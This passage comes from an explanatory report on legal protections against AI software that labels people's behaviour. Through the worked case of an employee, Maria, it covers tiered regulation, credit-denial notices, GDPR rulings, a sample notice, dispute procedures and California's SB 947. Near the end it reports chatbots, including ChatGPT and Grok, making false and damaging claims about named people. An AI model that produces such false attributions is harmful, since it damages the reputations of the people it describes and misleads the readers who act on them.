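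If the rules apply, a yes to the fourth, fifth or seventh question puts the practice in Tier 3, the strictest level for permitted uses. The employer would need evidence that the software works for that use, an independent review and a human reviewer with authority to overrule the result. A yes to the sixth question alone puts it in Tier 2, which requires explicit permission and a way for Maria to get the label corrected. Everything else falls into Tier 1, where she must at least get a plain explanation of the software and be able to delete her data.

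Some practices are presumptively prohibited, meaning they are banned unless someone can justify a narrow exception. One is a serious automated intervention without consent. The other is explaining someone's behaviour by a "core attribute", such as mental health or political commitment, when this involves secrecy or coercion and either a major decision or manipulation. Passing boredom isn't a core attribute. The ban would apply if the software secretly attributed Maria's slow replies to depression and her employer used that to dismiss her.

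The label "alcohol" is probably outside the scheme because it describes Maria's body, unless her employer treats it as evidence of something mental, such as poor self-control. The label that could harm her most may therefore be the least protected, as it is under the EU's ban on emotion recognition.

Horiuchi considers five objections to his scheme:

- It could make weak science look respectable. He replies that covering an attribution doesn't make it valid, and that a court or employer may have to reject it.
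- Brain data are special. He agrees that invasive devices need additional safeguards, but not that other inferences should escape the rules.
- Existing law is sufficient. He would add no duty that another law already imposes.
- The law should regulate only harmful activities. He calls this the most serious alternative and accepts it wherever a law can define the harmful act directly. His scheme would add protection earlier, when a label is stored or passed on.
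- The tiers are arbitrary. He concedes that they are provisional and that nobody has tested them.

The reply about harmful activities is convincing in Maria's case because a new manager could find an old label after everyone has forgotten how the software produced it.

### How the two proposals compare

Neither proposal includes a cost estimate. A Validity Case could be expensive because each important claim needs its own evidence and each employer must show that the evidence applies locally, although developers could share some results. Horiuchi's seven questions should be cheaper to answer when the stakes are low, but in Tier 3, testing and independent review could cost about as much as a Validity Case.

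They also differ on who should carry out the review. Mukundan and colleagues want a designated assessor for every Validity Case, and an independent one if the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or the institution has a reason to judge itself leniently. Horiuchi would allow internal review for some Tier 1 uses but require independent review in Tier 3. Where a practice affects a whole workforce, a works council, regulator or similar body must also be able to look for patterns that individual complaints would not reveal.

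The Validity Case is clearer than Horiuchi's scheme about what to do when the evidence fails. It specifies when to withdraw a claim, restrict its use or reopen past decisions, and it applies equally to "alcohol" and "disengagement". Horiuchi's scheme provides for correction and suspension, but has less detail on what should happen to other people affected by the same fault.

Horiuchi is more specific about what to do when the evidence is good. He treats accuracy and intrusion as separate problems, because an accurate inference can expose a secret or help someone exploit a weakness. Mukundan and colleagues agree that strong evidence can't override other legal limits, but they leave most of those limits to other laws. If software could detect Maria's depression perfectly, a Validity Case might confirm that the label was correct, but Horiuchi's rules could still stop her employer from secretly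 using it to dismiss her.

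## What must the person be told?

An employer that uses software to explain Maria's behaviour should tell her at least what explanation her manager saw, what evidence the software used and what the manager did as a result. No single law requires all of this. The oldest working example comes from consumer credit, where US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s.

### Reasons for refusing credit

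A US lender that refuses someone credit, or worsens the terms of credit she already has, must send her an adverse action notice. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. Having to state a reason makes it harder for a lender to hide a discriminatory one and gives the applicant a chance to spot a mistake.

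America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the lender can either state its reasons for refusing credit or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. The reasons must be specific. Under the rule quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that her credit score was too low. Almost any refused applicant could get either answer, and neither would tell her what to check.

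*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons given for an adverse decision must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a main reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because the applicant may find it baffling. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

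The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The commentary also covers decisions that combine a computer's score with a person's judgement. If the application fails on its score, the reasons must come from the scoring system. If it passes but a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses the application, they must come from both.

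A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers information from outside sources. The U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* requires anyone who takes adverse action against a consumer because of something in a consumer report, such as a credit agency's file, to notify her and disclose the credit score involved. According to a checklist on regalert.today, the notice must also identify the agency, state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it, and mention the right to a free copy of the file.

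Complying with the FCRA doesn't satisfy Regulation B. Even if a lender lists the main factors behind a credit score, Regulation B also entitles the applicant to the reasons for the refusal.

A refused borrower's rights also depend on how the lender got its information, a point PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes about rental records. The same could be true for Maria. The FCRA also covers reports for employment purposes, so it might apply if her employer bought a report about her from an outside agency, but probably wouldn't if the employer ran the software on its own recordings.

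### How a lender picks the reasons

A traditional scoring system gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose an applicant, Daniel, scores 150 when the pass mark is 200. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways for the lender to choose which reasons to give him for the refusal. The lender can compare his points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

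| Factor | Daniel | People who just passed | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60 | 65 | 5 | 95 | 35 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Time at address | 40 | 42 | 2 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 52 | 245 | 95 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces "share of credit limit in use" and "length of credit history". The second produces "missed payments" and "share of credit limit in use". Missed payments rank first in the second comparison but third in the first, because people who just passed had missed nearly as many payments as Daniel.

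Both answers are honest, but one explains why Daniel failed when others narrowly passed, and the other explains why he looks riskier than a typical applicant. A lender could avoid choosing between them by giving him all three reasons.

### When factors interact

Choosing reasons this way works well when each factor has its own points. It works badly when the effect of one factor depends on another, as it often does in machine-learning models. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, and its model gives these risks:

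| | Steady income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 4% | 6% |
| High debt | 7% | 20% |

Aisha, another invented applicant, has high debt and an irregular income, so the lender refuses her. Her risk is 16 points higher than that of someone with neither problem. High debt alone would add three points and irregular income alone two. The other 11 points come only from the combination.

A notice that lists "amount of debt" and "irregular income" would be accurate, but Aisha could easily misread it. She may think she has to fix both problems, when fixing either would bring her risk below 10%. If a friend with the same debt and a steady salary gets a loan, she may also suspect that the lender lied about the debt.

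The Shapley value, used earlier to divide the blame for a cancer between asbestos and smoking, would assign 8.5 of the 16 points to debt and 7.5 to income. The lender could use those numbers to decide which reason to put first, but Aisha couldn't tell from them how debt and income interact. She would learn more from a sentence that Regulation B doesn't require the lender to write: "We would have approved this loan if either your debt had been lower or your income had been steady."

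### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders that they must give reasons for refusing credit even if their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. Under Circular 2023-03, lenders also can't simply use the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if it doesn't reflect the actual reason for a refusal, according to ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023).

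The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. On the same day it also withdrew Circular 2024-06, on the use of algorithmic scores in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives three grounds: the CFPB now wants to issue guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The notice says in general terms that much past guidance went beyond the law, but its analysis identifies no error in either credit circular. It also says that withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

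The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* states that circulars impose no legal requirements. Regulation B therefore still requires a lender that uses AI to give specific and accurate reasons. CFPB enforcement has become less likely, although state attorneys general and bank regulators can also act. In January 2026, the CFPB repeated that it avoids guidance it considers unnecessary (Federal Register, 2026).

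The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The changes listed in the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) concern policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes, but not the duty to give reasons.

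### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When it allows such a decision, the person usually has a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A credit agency could try to avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions by arguing that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. The bank, however, might not know how the agency had reached the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. In the US, by contrast, a lender's notice has to state that the agency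 did not make the decision.

The ruling matters to Maria because her manager formally makes the decisions about her. If he sends home everyone whose alcohol figure is above 50% without asking questions, a court could well treat the software's figure as the decision. If he reads the list, talks to Maria and makes up his own mind, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

### The ten-euro phone contract

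The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain came from a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK asked how the company had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled for her in 2019, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already done enough, so she went back to court.

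An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before hers and the six months after, so that she could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it, a position the CFPB also took in its withdrawn circular.

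The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different, and an explanation like that would have helped Aisha.

The court also distinguished the explanation from the profile itself. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the phone operator a different assessment from the one it sent CK, she was entitled to see the operator's version and to be told why the two differed.

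A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that it was up to the Austrian court to decide the dispute.

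This division is sensible because few people could use a formula, but a company that never has to show its formula to anyone could invent a simple explanation. CK's case shows that the danger is real, because the information she received pointed to the opposite of the result the operator acted on.

Some of these rights don't depend on Article 22. Maria can ask her employer for the personal data it holds about her, whether a person or software makes the decisions. The court noted that the GDPR's rules on informing people also cover data a company generates itself, so the employer can't treat "alcohol, 19%" as exempt because it produced the estimate. But a right to ask is of little use to someone who doesn't know the software exists, whereas a credit applicant gets a notice without having to ask.

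### Notice under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will fill part of that gap. Before using a high-risk AI system at work, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives. The category includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so software that rates Maria's calls would probably qualify. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right isn't limited to decisions a computer makes alone.

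An amendment has postponed the EU's high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Separately from the high-risk rules, the Act requires that people be told when emotion recognition software is analysing them. That duty probably wouldn't cover an alcohol detector, for the same reason that the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work probably doesn't.

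### What transfers from credit to behaviour

A lender's reasons describe how it made its decision, whereas an attribution makes a claim about the person. If the lender's model counted the age of Daniel's car against him, "age of automobile" is a true reason for the refusal, even if old cars have nothing to do with unpaid loans. In Maria's case, "slow replies and unclear consonants" may accurately explain why the software gave alcohol a 19% probability, even though she had drunk only water.

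An accurate account of how the software works could make a false attribution more convincing, because specific evidence sounds like proof. Maria's notice should therefore distinguish what the software detected from what nobody has established.

The notice also has to cover more than facts about Maria. Daniel's reasons all come from his own record, but Maria's 19% depends partly on how often other people drink before calls. With the Friday figure used earlier, the same recording would have produced 54%. A notice that mentioned only her speech would leave out the input she is least likely to guess and her employer is least likely to have checked. The notice should also list every cause the software considered, because if the software missed one, the probabilities it gave the others are too high.

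The timing should also differ from that of a credit notice, which follows a decision. A label can damage Maria's reputation even if nobody makes a decision based on it, so the duty to tell her should begin when someone sees or stores the label.

Much of credit law applies easily to AI explanations of behaviour. "Our software identified a concern" is no better a reason than "your score was too low". If the software flags Maria but her manager disciplines her for missing a deadline, the notice should give the deadline as the reason. If the flag also counted, the notice should give both. The FCRA also puts the duty to notify on whoever acts on the report, which suits chatbots because if the manager pastes a transcript into one, his employer, unlike the chatbot's developer, knows who Maria is and how to reach her.

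A notice duty is unlikely to help a woman whose brother asks a chatbot why she missed dinner. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and making him send her a form would be absurd. Limits on what the chatbot infers and stores would protect her better.

### A notice for Maria

The CFPB publishes a sample credit notice with spaces for the date, the applicant's name and the reasons for the decision, and lets lenders design their own. A notice for Maria could be almost as short. This one assumes that her manager saw the original list and asked her to postpone a drive to a client:

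> 3 November 2026
>
> Dear Maria,
>
> Software analysed the sound of your video call at 2.10 this afternoon and detected slow replies and unclear speech. It gave these possible explanations: illness or medication, 28%; tiredness or bad audio, 28%; alcohol, 19%; disengagement, 9%; none of these, 15%. Your manager saw this list at 2.25 and asked you to postpone your drive to a client. We have taken no other action. This is not a finding that you were ill or had been drinking. The software had no information about your health, your workload or your usual way of speaking, and it did not test your connection. The percentages depend on our estimates of how common each cause is among all callers, which we have not checked. If alcohol were twice as common as we assumed, its figure would be 32%. If your speech had been clear, the alcohol figure would have been below 1%. You can see the recording and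 reply to this notice by writing to Anna Berg in human resources, who does not report to your manager. You do not have to give us medical details. We will delete the list on 3 December unless you ask us to keep it.

The notice contains numbers because readers may think a word such as "possibly" is only there to be polite. The two "if" sentences follow the Court of Justice's suggestion to show how different data would have changed the result. They describe only the software's calculation and don't mean that Maria could have avoided suspicion by speaking more clearly, which would be cruel to tell someone with a speech disorder.

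An employer would most like to cut the sentence about unchecked estimates, but Maria needs it to judge how much weight the list deserves. An employer that is embarrassed to write it can measure the base rate or stop showing the percentages.

Sending a notice doesn't make the analysis lawful. In the EU, the limits on inferring emotions and health would still apply. If the manager had seen only a message that Maria sounded different from usual, Maria's notice could have been two or three sentences long.

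### Secret monitoring for safety

The best argument for secrecy is that warning people helps them avoid detection. A bus driver who knows that a sensor analyses his breath might cover the sensor, and one who knows which days his employer checks calls might drink on other days.

This justifies less secrecy than it seems to. An employer can announce that it tests drivers without announcing when, as police forces do with random breath tests. Drivers who know about a sensor may also decide not to drink before work, which prevents more harm than catching them afterwards. Secrecy doesn't help with illness or drowsiness, since a driver who doesn't know he has a sleep disorder has no reason to hide it and would benefit from finding out.

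A short delay is easier to defend. If a manager thinks a driver about to leave the depot is drunk, he can stop the bus and arrange a test before he explains the software's output. If Maria seems to be having a stroke, he should call an ambulance before anyone writes a notice. In both cases he can tell the person everything within hours.

Longer secrecy should require a law, not just a manager's decision. Article 23 of the GDPR similarly allows EU countries to restrict people's rights to information by legislation, but only where this is necessary and proportionate. The legislation must contain safeguards against abuse and, where relevant, provide for people to be told about the restriction unless that would defeat its purpose. An employer that secretly analyses everyone's voice in case somebody has been drinking would struggle to meet these conditions, particularly if it could use a breath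 test instead.

### The distress of being told

Notices can upset people. Of the 1,065 slurred calls in the original calculation, 865 came from people who had not been drinking, and each of them would get a letter that mentioned alcohol. Someone who reads that she may be ill could worry for weeks when a bad microphone had made her speech sound slurred. Reactions would probably vary, as they do among people who learn that they are at risk of psychosis.

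An employer who says nothing out of kindness spares Maria only from knowing about the label. Her manager has still read it, and she can't correct him if she doesn't know it exists. If 865 notices would cause too much distress, the employer has a reason to generate fewer labels.

The argument for not telling the person is stronger when nobody else has seen the result. Suppose software on Maria's own phone detects a gradual change in her speech that might be an early sign of a neurological disease. Some people would want to know, and others would prefer not to hear a guess about an illness they can't prevent. The software can ask her in advance which kinds of result she wants, but it should tell her about sudden changes that need urgent treatment, such as signs of a stroke, whatever she chose.

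Her employer can't offer her the same choice once it has the result, because she would be declining to read something her manager already knows. It can still tell her considerately. Someone she trusts could speak to her before she gets the letter, start with what happened on the call, and ask how she is before mentioning any percentages.

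## How can a person contest an explanation of their own behaviour?

A person can contest an explanation of their behaviour by offering evidence of a different cause, or by making whoever relies on the explanation prove it. The law helps most with plain facts, such as Daniel's income, which he can correct by sending the lender a payslip. Maria has no document showing that she was paying attention at 2.10 on a Tuesday afternoon.

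Drunkenness is easier to disprove, but only for a few hours. The body clears a glass of wine in that time, so a breath test the next morning would not show whether Maria had been drinking. By then her best defence may be to give the real cause of her slurred speech. If that was multiple sclerosis, she would have to disclose the illness to her employer.

### Who should have to prove it?

Mukundan and colleagues place the burden of proof on the institution that relies on an inference about a person, because the person may have no means of disproving it. They argue that nobody should have to prove an unknowable "true" trait to get a review. If an employer can't show that an employee was disengaged, it should stop using that label.

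This rule also makes practical sense because the employer, unlike Maria, has the recording, chose the software and could have measured the base rate.

If employers needed proof to discipline someone, some employees who really were drunk would escape punishment. But an employer wouldn't need proof to take precautions, such as postponing Maria's drive.

Employment law often requires less. Since a 1978 case about the retailer British Home Stores, British tribunals reviewing a dismissal for misconduct have asked whether the employer honestly believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and investigated reasonably. Maria could therefore lose even if she was sober. Most private employers in the US can dismiss staff without giving a reason, unless a contract or statute requires one.

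### How much is Maria's word worth?

Suppose Maria says she had not been drinking. Every sober caller would say the same, and so would perhaps 80% of those who had been drinking. In the original calculation, 865 of the 1,065 slurred callers were sober and 200 had been drinking. All 865 sober callers and 160 of the drinkers would deny drinking, so Maria's denial lowers the probability that she had been drinking only from 19% to 16%.

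A card showing that she had a dental injection an hour before the call would change the estimate far more. Suppose people with numb mouths drink as often as other callers, so that five in every 1,000 had been drinking. At the slurring rates used earlier, about 498 of the 995 sober callers and three of the five drinkers would slur. The probability that she had been drinking falls to 0.6%.

The card shows that the software compared Maria with the wrong people, though it doesn't prove that she was sober. Mukundan and colleagues make a similar point about a job applicant who explains a career break. The applicant only has to give a reason to think that the original comparison doesn't fit, and doesn't have to supply a new probability.

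Maria's manager also has to believe her. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word too little credit. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom an all-white jury disbelieves despite good evidence of his innocence. A manager who accepts one employee's story about the dentist but doubts Maria's because of her accent commits testimonial injustice.

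A manager might instead trust the software over every employee equally. That involves no prejudice against Maria, so it falls outside Fricker's definition, but she is no more likely to get a fair hearing. The label can also discredit her reply before she gives it. If it suggests a drinking problem, her manager may think anyone with one would deny it, and if it suggests depression, he may think she doesn't realise how ill she is.

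A person who contests an explanation may also be honestly mistaken, because people often don't know what caused their own behaviour. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

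Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own history, and what they are paying attention to, better than an observer does. So Maria's word is good evidence about whether she had been to the dentist, but weaker evidence about why her replies were slow. She can also be wrong about her own attention, since experimenters who interrupt readers at random find that some are daydreaming without having noticed. But software that copies annotators' guesses is no better a source of evidence about her attention.

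### Disputing a credit file

US credit law gives borrowers a detailed procedure for disputing what a credit agency has on file. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out the steps:

1. The borrower tells the agency that an item is wrong or incomplete.
2. Within five business days, the agency passes the dispute to whoever supplied the item.
3. The agency investigates free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if the borrower sends more relevant information in that time. It must consider what she sends.
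4. If the item is inaccurate or incomplete, or the agency can't verify it, the agency must correct or delete it.
5. The agency tells the borrower the result within five business days.
6. If she still disagrees, she can add a short statement, which the agency must include or summarise whenever it reports the item.

If the agency helps her write the statement, it may limit it to 100 words. The agency can also reject a dispute as frivolous, for example if she hasn't sent enough information to investigate.

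The fourth step helps Maria most because it removes claims that nobody can verify. Under this rule, her employer would have to delete "disengagement, 9%". The danger is that the employer would "verify" the label by rerunning the software and getting 9% again.

Something similar happens with credit files. ProPublica (2026) describes Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. All three big US credit bureaus told her they had verified that the debt was hers, but they didn't address her documents. She later sent a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it didn't believe the dispute came from her.

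Disputing errors in credit reports has worked for many people. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes a study in which 1,001 people checked their credit reports with a researcher's help. Of the 262 who disputed potentially important errors, 206 (79%) got at least one change. When the researchers checked the files of 202 of these people a year later, a deleted item had reappeared for only two.

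The researchers re-interviewed 121 people whose disputes had failed. Of these, 84 still thought an item was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Among the 56 who said the bureau had told them the result, 29 said it gave no reason.

Those figures are old, and most borrowers have no researcher to help them. More recent evidence comes from consumer complaints that the CFPB forwards to the bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of such complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, the only one of the three under a new legal order to reform how it handles disputes, showed no similar fall.

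The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate, and that credit-repair firms file large numbers of them. Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. Even if every extra complaint was worthless and Experian's complaints grew at the same pace as the total, its rate would only have roughly halved, to about 10%. Weaker enforcement probably explains some of the fall below that.

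Investigating disputes also takes enough staff. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes about 38 million items, or about 222,000 per worker. It says it has since hired more. An employer with a few disputes a month could investigate each one properly, but an employer that labels every call would have too many to do so.

### Correcting an opinion under the GDPR

The GDPR entitles people to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. While an employer checks a disputed item, the employee can also require the employer to stop using it for most purposes.

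It is less clear how these rights apply to opinions. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, since the term includes opinions and assessments about a person. But he couldn't use the right to correction to improve his answers, because the court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and an exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day. He could object if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments did not accurately record the examiner's assessment.

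Maria's employer could use this ruling to argue that "alcohol, 19%" is accurate because the software did calculate 19%. Maria can fairly reply that the employer keeps the list to judge why she slurred her speech, and that a figure ignoring her dental injection is at least incomplete for that purpose. The GDPR would let her add a statement to the figure, but this is a weaker remedy than removing the label.

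The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a way to close this gap in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, published in 2019. Their right would apply to inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and inform important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
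- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. Maria could argue that slow replies are a poor basis for judging engagement, without having to show that she was engaged. Her employer would have to defend using them.

The word "reasonable" leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever decides the dispute. The proposal would also add costs for organisations that make many harmless inferences, although its limits exclude most of those inferences. It still suits "disengaged" better than existing rights do, because the dispute would be about a question that can be answered with evidence.

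### California's SB 947

California's SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. ABC News describes it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, but the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) only forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system for discipline or dismissal. If an employer relies on one "primarily", it must:

- have a person corroborate the decision
- stop using the software's output for it if that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading
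- tell the employee in writing, when it announces the decision, that it relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed the decision, and whom she can contact
- give her, if she asks, a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the software used

The law also shifts part of the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That helps because Maria couldn't know how much weight her manager gave a percentage. But only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring such a case, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

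The law also forbids employers from using these systems to infer a protected status, which in California includes disability. The label "illness" could therefore be unlawful if the suspected illness counts as a disability.

Its main weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the software's output using the same data that produced it. Someone could listen to Maria's recording, hear the same slurring and agree that she sounded drunk. An earlier version required an independent investigation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Lawmakers also removed a ban on using predictions of a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions in employment decisions, and replaced the right to a copy of 12 months of data with the right to a description. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that the governor had vetoed a similar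 bill as overly broad in October 2025. Lawmakers may have made these cuts to get his signature.

SB 947 gives Maria someone to contact but no right to have her reply considered. It also doesn't cover a missed promotion or a postponed drive.

### Do human reviewers correct the software?

People who review software's conclusions, even experts, often defer to them. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the rating was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

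Reviewers did better in a study of real decisions at a US child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused software to display wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

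The two studies differ in many ways, but one difference bears directly on SB 947. The radiologists looked at the same images that the AI had supposedly rated, while the hotline staff also had the caller's account and other records. A reviewer who only listens again to Maria's call resembles the radiologists but has a harder task, since listeners in the experiment described earlier were right only 56% of the time about whether a speaker was drunk.

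Explaining the software's reasoning to reviewers may not help. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance that year with designs that made people think for themselves, for example by deciding before they saw the AI's answer, though participants liked these designs less. Maria's reviewer should likewise read her reply and check her evidence before looking at the percentages.

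### Does "probably" protect the speaker?

A person can sue for defamation if someone makes a false statement about her to another person and it damages her reputation. In the US, whoever made the statement must also have been at fault. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation over a response ChatGPT gave a journalist in 2023. The response falsely described a lawsuit unrelated to Walters as accusing him of embezzling money from a gun-rights group.

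A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes, and he had quickly established that the claim was false, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no loss. The disclaimer helped OpenAI, but the ruling is weak evidence that a disclaimer always protects the developer. Maria's manager, unlike the journalist, might believe what he reads and act on it.

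Later cases test other parts of that ruling. The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over a false claim in an AI-written search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false claims by its chatbot, but the two sides settled in August 2025 without a ruling. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg, Germany, ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded.

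A hedge gives a speaker limited protection against a defamation claim. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that adding "in my opinion" doesn't protect a statement that implies a false fact. A speaker is safer if he gives the facts he relies on, so that readers can see which part is a guess. "She slurred two words, so she had probably been drinking" gives those facts, while "She probably has a drinking problem" suggests that the speaker knows more than he has said. English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect her, and that there are grounds to investigate. All three can be defamatory, but the first is the most serious.

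These rules are hard to apply to percentages. If the software is calibrated and Maria was sober, "alcohol, 19%" is not obviously false. She would have a better argument against the 55% produced by leaving most causes off the list, because it misstates what the evidence shows. Many courts also protect honest messages between people with a legitimate shared interest, such as a manager and a personnel officer. Defamation law is therefore unlikely to help her much against her employer.

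A person can complain under data protection law without proving damage to their reputation. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The same answer correctly gave his home town and number of children. Noyb argued that a disclaimer can't make inaccurate personal data lawful.

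### Copies, summaries and model memory

Correcting the original record is not enough if other copies remain in use. By the time Maria's employer withdraws the list, her manager may have emailed it to a colleague or asked a chatbot to summarise her month.

Summaries are especially hard to correct because they can drop both the probability and the words that expressed doubt. Mukundan and colleagues give a medical example in which a summary turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". If a summary changes "alcohol, 19%" to "alcohol issue in November", a search for the original wording won't find the summary.

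When a US credit agency deletes an item, it must notify earlier recipients only if the borrower asks and names them. She can name anyone who received the item within the past two years for employment purposes, or within the past six months for other purposes. The GDPR is better for someone who doesn't know who received the data. It requires an organisation to pass corrections on to every recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and to identify the recipients if the person asks.

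A chatbot can store a claim in a saved note or in the model itself. A saved note about Maria is ordinary text that a user can delete. A claim learned in training is spread across the model's parameters, so nobody can correct it by editing a line. In an earlier complaint, from 2024, noyb said OpenAI had told a public figure that it could block information about him but not correct his wrong date of birth.

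Researchers are working on "unlearning", which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, but the removal can be superficial. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models kept on average 21% of the knowledge that certain unlearning methods were supposed to remove, and that this rose to 83% after the models were compressed to save memory. Keeping disputed labels out of the training data from the start is safer. An employer that retrains its software on past calls should first correct or remove Maria's disputed label.

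### Maria's challenge

Suppose Maria had drunk nothing and had come to the call straight from the dentist. The notice of 3 November reaches her at five o'clock, and her challenge goes like this:

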